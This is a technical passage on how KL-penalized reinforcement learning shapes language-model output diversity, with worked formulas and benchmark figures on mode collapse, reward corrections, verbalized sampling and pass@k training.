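In the first row, equal rewards preserve the reference policy's odds at any $\beta$. In the second row, a small difference in reward almost entirely determines the policy once $\beta$ is small. In the third row, B gets an extra reward of $0.1\ln4\approx0.139$, which produces an even split at $\beta=0.1$ but a very uneven one at $\beta=0.01$.

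### From preserving diversity to losing it

In an early account of these formulas, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) emphasize that the penalty preserves variety in a model's output. If one answer has the highest reward, the optimal model under reward alone gives only that answer. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model is supposed to produce a range of text. They cite reports of reduced fluency and variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks.

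The optimal policy under the penalty has the form of a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence. Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why penalized training keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. They acknowledge that the penalty can be written as part of the reward, but that reward then contains the logarithm of the current policy's probability. They therefore doubt that reward maximization is the right way to describe the method.

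GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings specify an optimum concentrated on very few answers. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value, the better answer is $e^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers, in the sense that every answer keeps a positive probability. The proof is correct, but that probability can be as small as $10^{-43}$, which is too small to provide variety in practice.

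When correct answers all earn the same reward, as is common in mathematics, the KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A correct answer that the reference model rarely gives therefore stays rare relative to the others.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to raise the rewards of rare good answers by just enough to offset this. Their method takes the good answer that the reference finds most likely, calls it $z$, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

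$$r(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

All good answers are then equally likely at the optimum. The table's last row gives this reward for the example with answers A and B. The method avoids much of the usual work of specifying a log-probability reward, because the good answers have equal target probabilities and the reference model supplies the other probabilities. But the designer still needs to know $\beta$, which is set in the training code.

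### Objective, optimization and data

To test their method, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model many times with different values of $\beta$ and random seeds. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. With the modified reward, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

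The optimum of the ordinary objective doesn't fully explain the collapse. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy has the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The original model produced 1s more often, so a run that ends with only 2s cannot have reached the optimum, and the training process must have caused its collapse.

Without an entropy or KL term, training can narrow a model's answers even when there is no sampling noise. For example, a model might have one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and start with 30% on one correct answer, 20% on another and 50% on a wrong one. If it follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the two correct answers have probabilities of 82% and 17% by the time the model is right 99% of the time. Both earn the same reward, but each one's score rises in proportion to its current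 probability, so the score of the more likely answer rises faster.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies how probabilities change during training, but attributes the pressure toward a few outcomes to the expected-return objective itself. It argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. The expected value of that ratio is the sum of all the rewards, which is the same for any policy that gives every outcome some chance. But if the learner treats the denominator as fixed when computing each update, the updates increase $\sum_y r(y)\ln\pi(y)$, which is highest when probabilities are proportional to rewards. Rewards of 0.9 and 1 then lead to probabilities of about 47% and 53%. The divided reward depends on the policy, as the gradient of a concave goal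 does, so it isn't a Markov reward.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes lost diversity to reverse KL, the penalty above, which averages over the trained model's answers. Forward KL averages over the target's answers instead, so a model does badly if it misses any answer that the target often gives. The paper's method trains models to match a target built from each group of sampled answers. On a benchmark of hard combinatorial problems in text form, it achieves a quality ratio of 43.9%, against 40.1% for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm.

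GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reverse KL leads to collapse when a model is too simple to represent the target. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly reaches the same distribution with forward or reverse KL, so the result is diverse only if the target is. They add that replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the target and does not turn training into forward-KL matching. The benchmark result doesn't settle the dispute, because the new method changes both the target and the way of matching it, and it minimizes a squared error rather than forward KL.

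A third possible cause lies in the data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers prefer familiar text, and that a reward learned from their ratings inherits this preference. They model the learned reward as the answer's true quality plus $c\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $c$ measures the preference for text that the reference model finds likely. The optimum then becomes proportional to

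$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+c/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

If A and B are equally good and $c=\beta$, the reference's 80/20 split becomes 94/6. The raters have in effect added a log-probability reward with the opposite sign to GX-Chen and colleagues' correction. The effect of the data also depends on the objective, since the same preference has a stronger effect when $\beta$ is smaller.

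To check for this preference, *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $c$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one large model measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they support the direction of the effect but don't measure how much it sharpens a real model.

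Human taste cannot explain a loss of diversity in training that relies on automatic checks. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a frequent pattern in this training: a model becomes more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem when given several. According to *PRISM* (2026), once a model's attempts are all variants of one solution, further reinforcement learning has nothing new to reward.

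### Asking for a list

The trained model can still produce some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked it for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. On a diversity scale with a maximum of 100, this raised the average score from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems. Most of the gain came from asking for several answers together, since asking for five answers without probabilities scored 58.8 for jokes and 18.3 for poems.

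*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage with GPT-4o, compared with 77.6% for the original version of verbalized sampling. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Part of the difference comes from where the instruction appears. When both instructions were in the system prompt, verbalized sampling had higher coverage with both models at the same 100-answer limit.

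When a model outputs a list, a single output can contain variety. A model that always gave the same list of five different jokes would be deterministic, but its user would still see five jokes. An ordinary reward on lists, with no entropy or KL term, could make that the only optimal behavior.

### The best of several samples

If the samples are independent, however, a goal that scores them together can require a stochastic policy. Developers often draw $k$ answers from a model and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct. The probability of this is called pass@k.

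Suppose a question has two plausible answers. Given everything the model can see, the first is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Drawing two independent samples is then like searching for the prize on the fork in two runs without memory. If the model gives the first answer with probability $p$ each time, it succeeds with probability

$$1-0.6(1-p)^2-0.4p^2=0.76-(p-0.6)^2.$$

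The best choice is $p=0.6$, which succeeds 76% of the time, against 60% for always giving the first answer.

As on the fork, the best probability of giving the first answer moves toward one half as the number of attempts grows. With $k$ samples, the best odds are $1.5^{1/(k-1)}$ to 1, so with four samples the model should give the first answer about 53% of the time. In this two-answer case, an entropy bonus of weight $k-1$ leads to the same policy if the reward for each answer is the logarithm of its probability of being right.

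An entropy bonus on the ordinary reward for a correct answer is less suitable because the right weight for the bonus depends on the question. With two samples, the right weight is 0.49 if the two possible answers have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 of being correct, and 0.36 if the chances are 0.9 and 0.1. Training directly for pass@2 can give the best policy on both questions, but an entropy bonus with a single weight cannot.

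Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to train for this score. Their method draws $n$ answers to a problem, of which $c$ are correct, and considers every possible group of $k$. The share of groups with at least one correct answer is

$$\rho(n,c,k)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which on average equals pass@k. Each correct answer then receives a training reward of $k/n$. Each incorrect one receives $k/n$ times $\rho(n-1,c,k-1)$, the chance that $k-1$ of the other answers would include a correct one. For four answers, one of them correct, and $k=2$, the correct answer receives $\tfrac12$ and each incorrect one $\tfrac16$. If three are correct, all four receive $\tfrac12$, since every pair already contains a correct answer and there is nothing to gain. An answer's training reward thus depends on what else the model produced.

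Two models were trained, then tested on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage solved with 1, 8 and 16 samples.

| Model | Trained for | 1 sample | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | One sample | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | Entropy-bonus baseline | 20.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | Best of 8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | One sample | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
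| Llama3.1-8B | Entropy-bonus baseline | 48.5 | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Best of 8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

Training for the best of eight samples clearly improved the scores on eight and sixteen samples, more than the entropy bonus did, but lowered the single-sample score by one to three points. Walder and Karkhanis report that reducing $k$ during training can improve both single-sample and multi-sample scores.

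These results are consistent with a deterministic optimal policy for MATH. Each problem has a fixed correct answer, so a model that always gave it would score 100% for every $k$. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per sample, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its slope in $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k=8$ the slope is 3.8 at $p=0.1$ and 0.06 at $p=0.5$, whereas for single-sample training it is always 1. Training for pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. The optimal policy is stochastic only when the model cannot tell which answer is right, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.4. Walder and Karkhanis credit earlier work with showing that an uncertain reward has this effect when the goal is the expected maximum over several samples.

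*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) refines the method for rewards that can take any value. It finds that one of Walder and Karkhanis's estimators points in the right direction on average but gives sampled answers too much credit overall, which can steer training toward worse answers. The paper derives a corrected version.

All these methods keep the samples independent. Coordinating the two samples in the example would guarantee success without randomness, as it did for two runs on the fork. *Cast a Wider Net* (2026) applies this idea to programming problems, where independent attempts often repeat nearly the same reasoning. Its method coordinates the attempts to explore different strategies.
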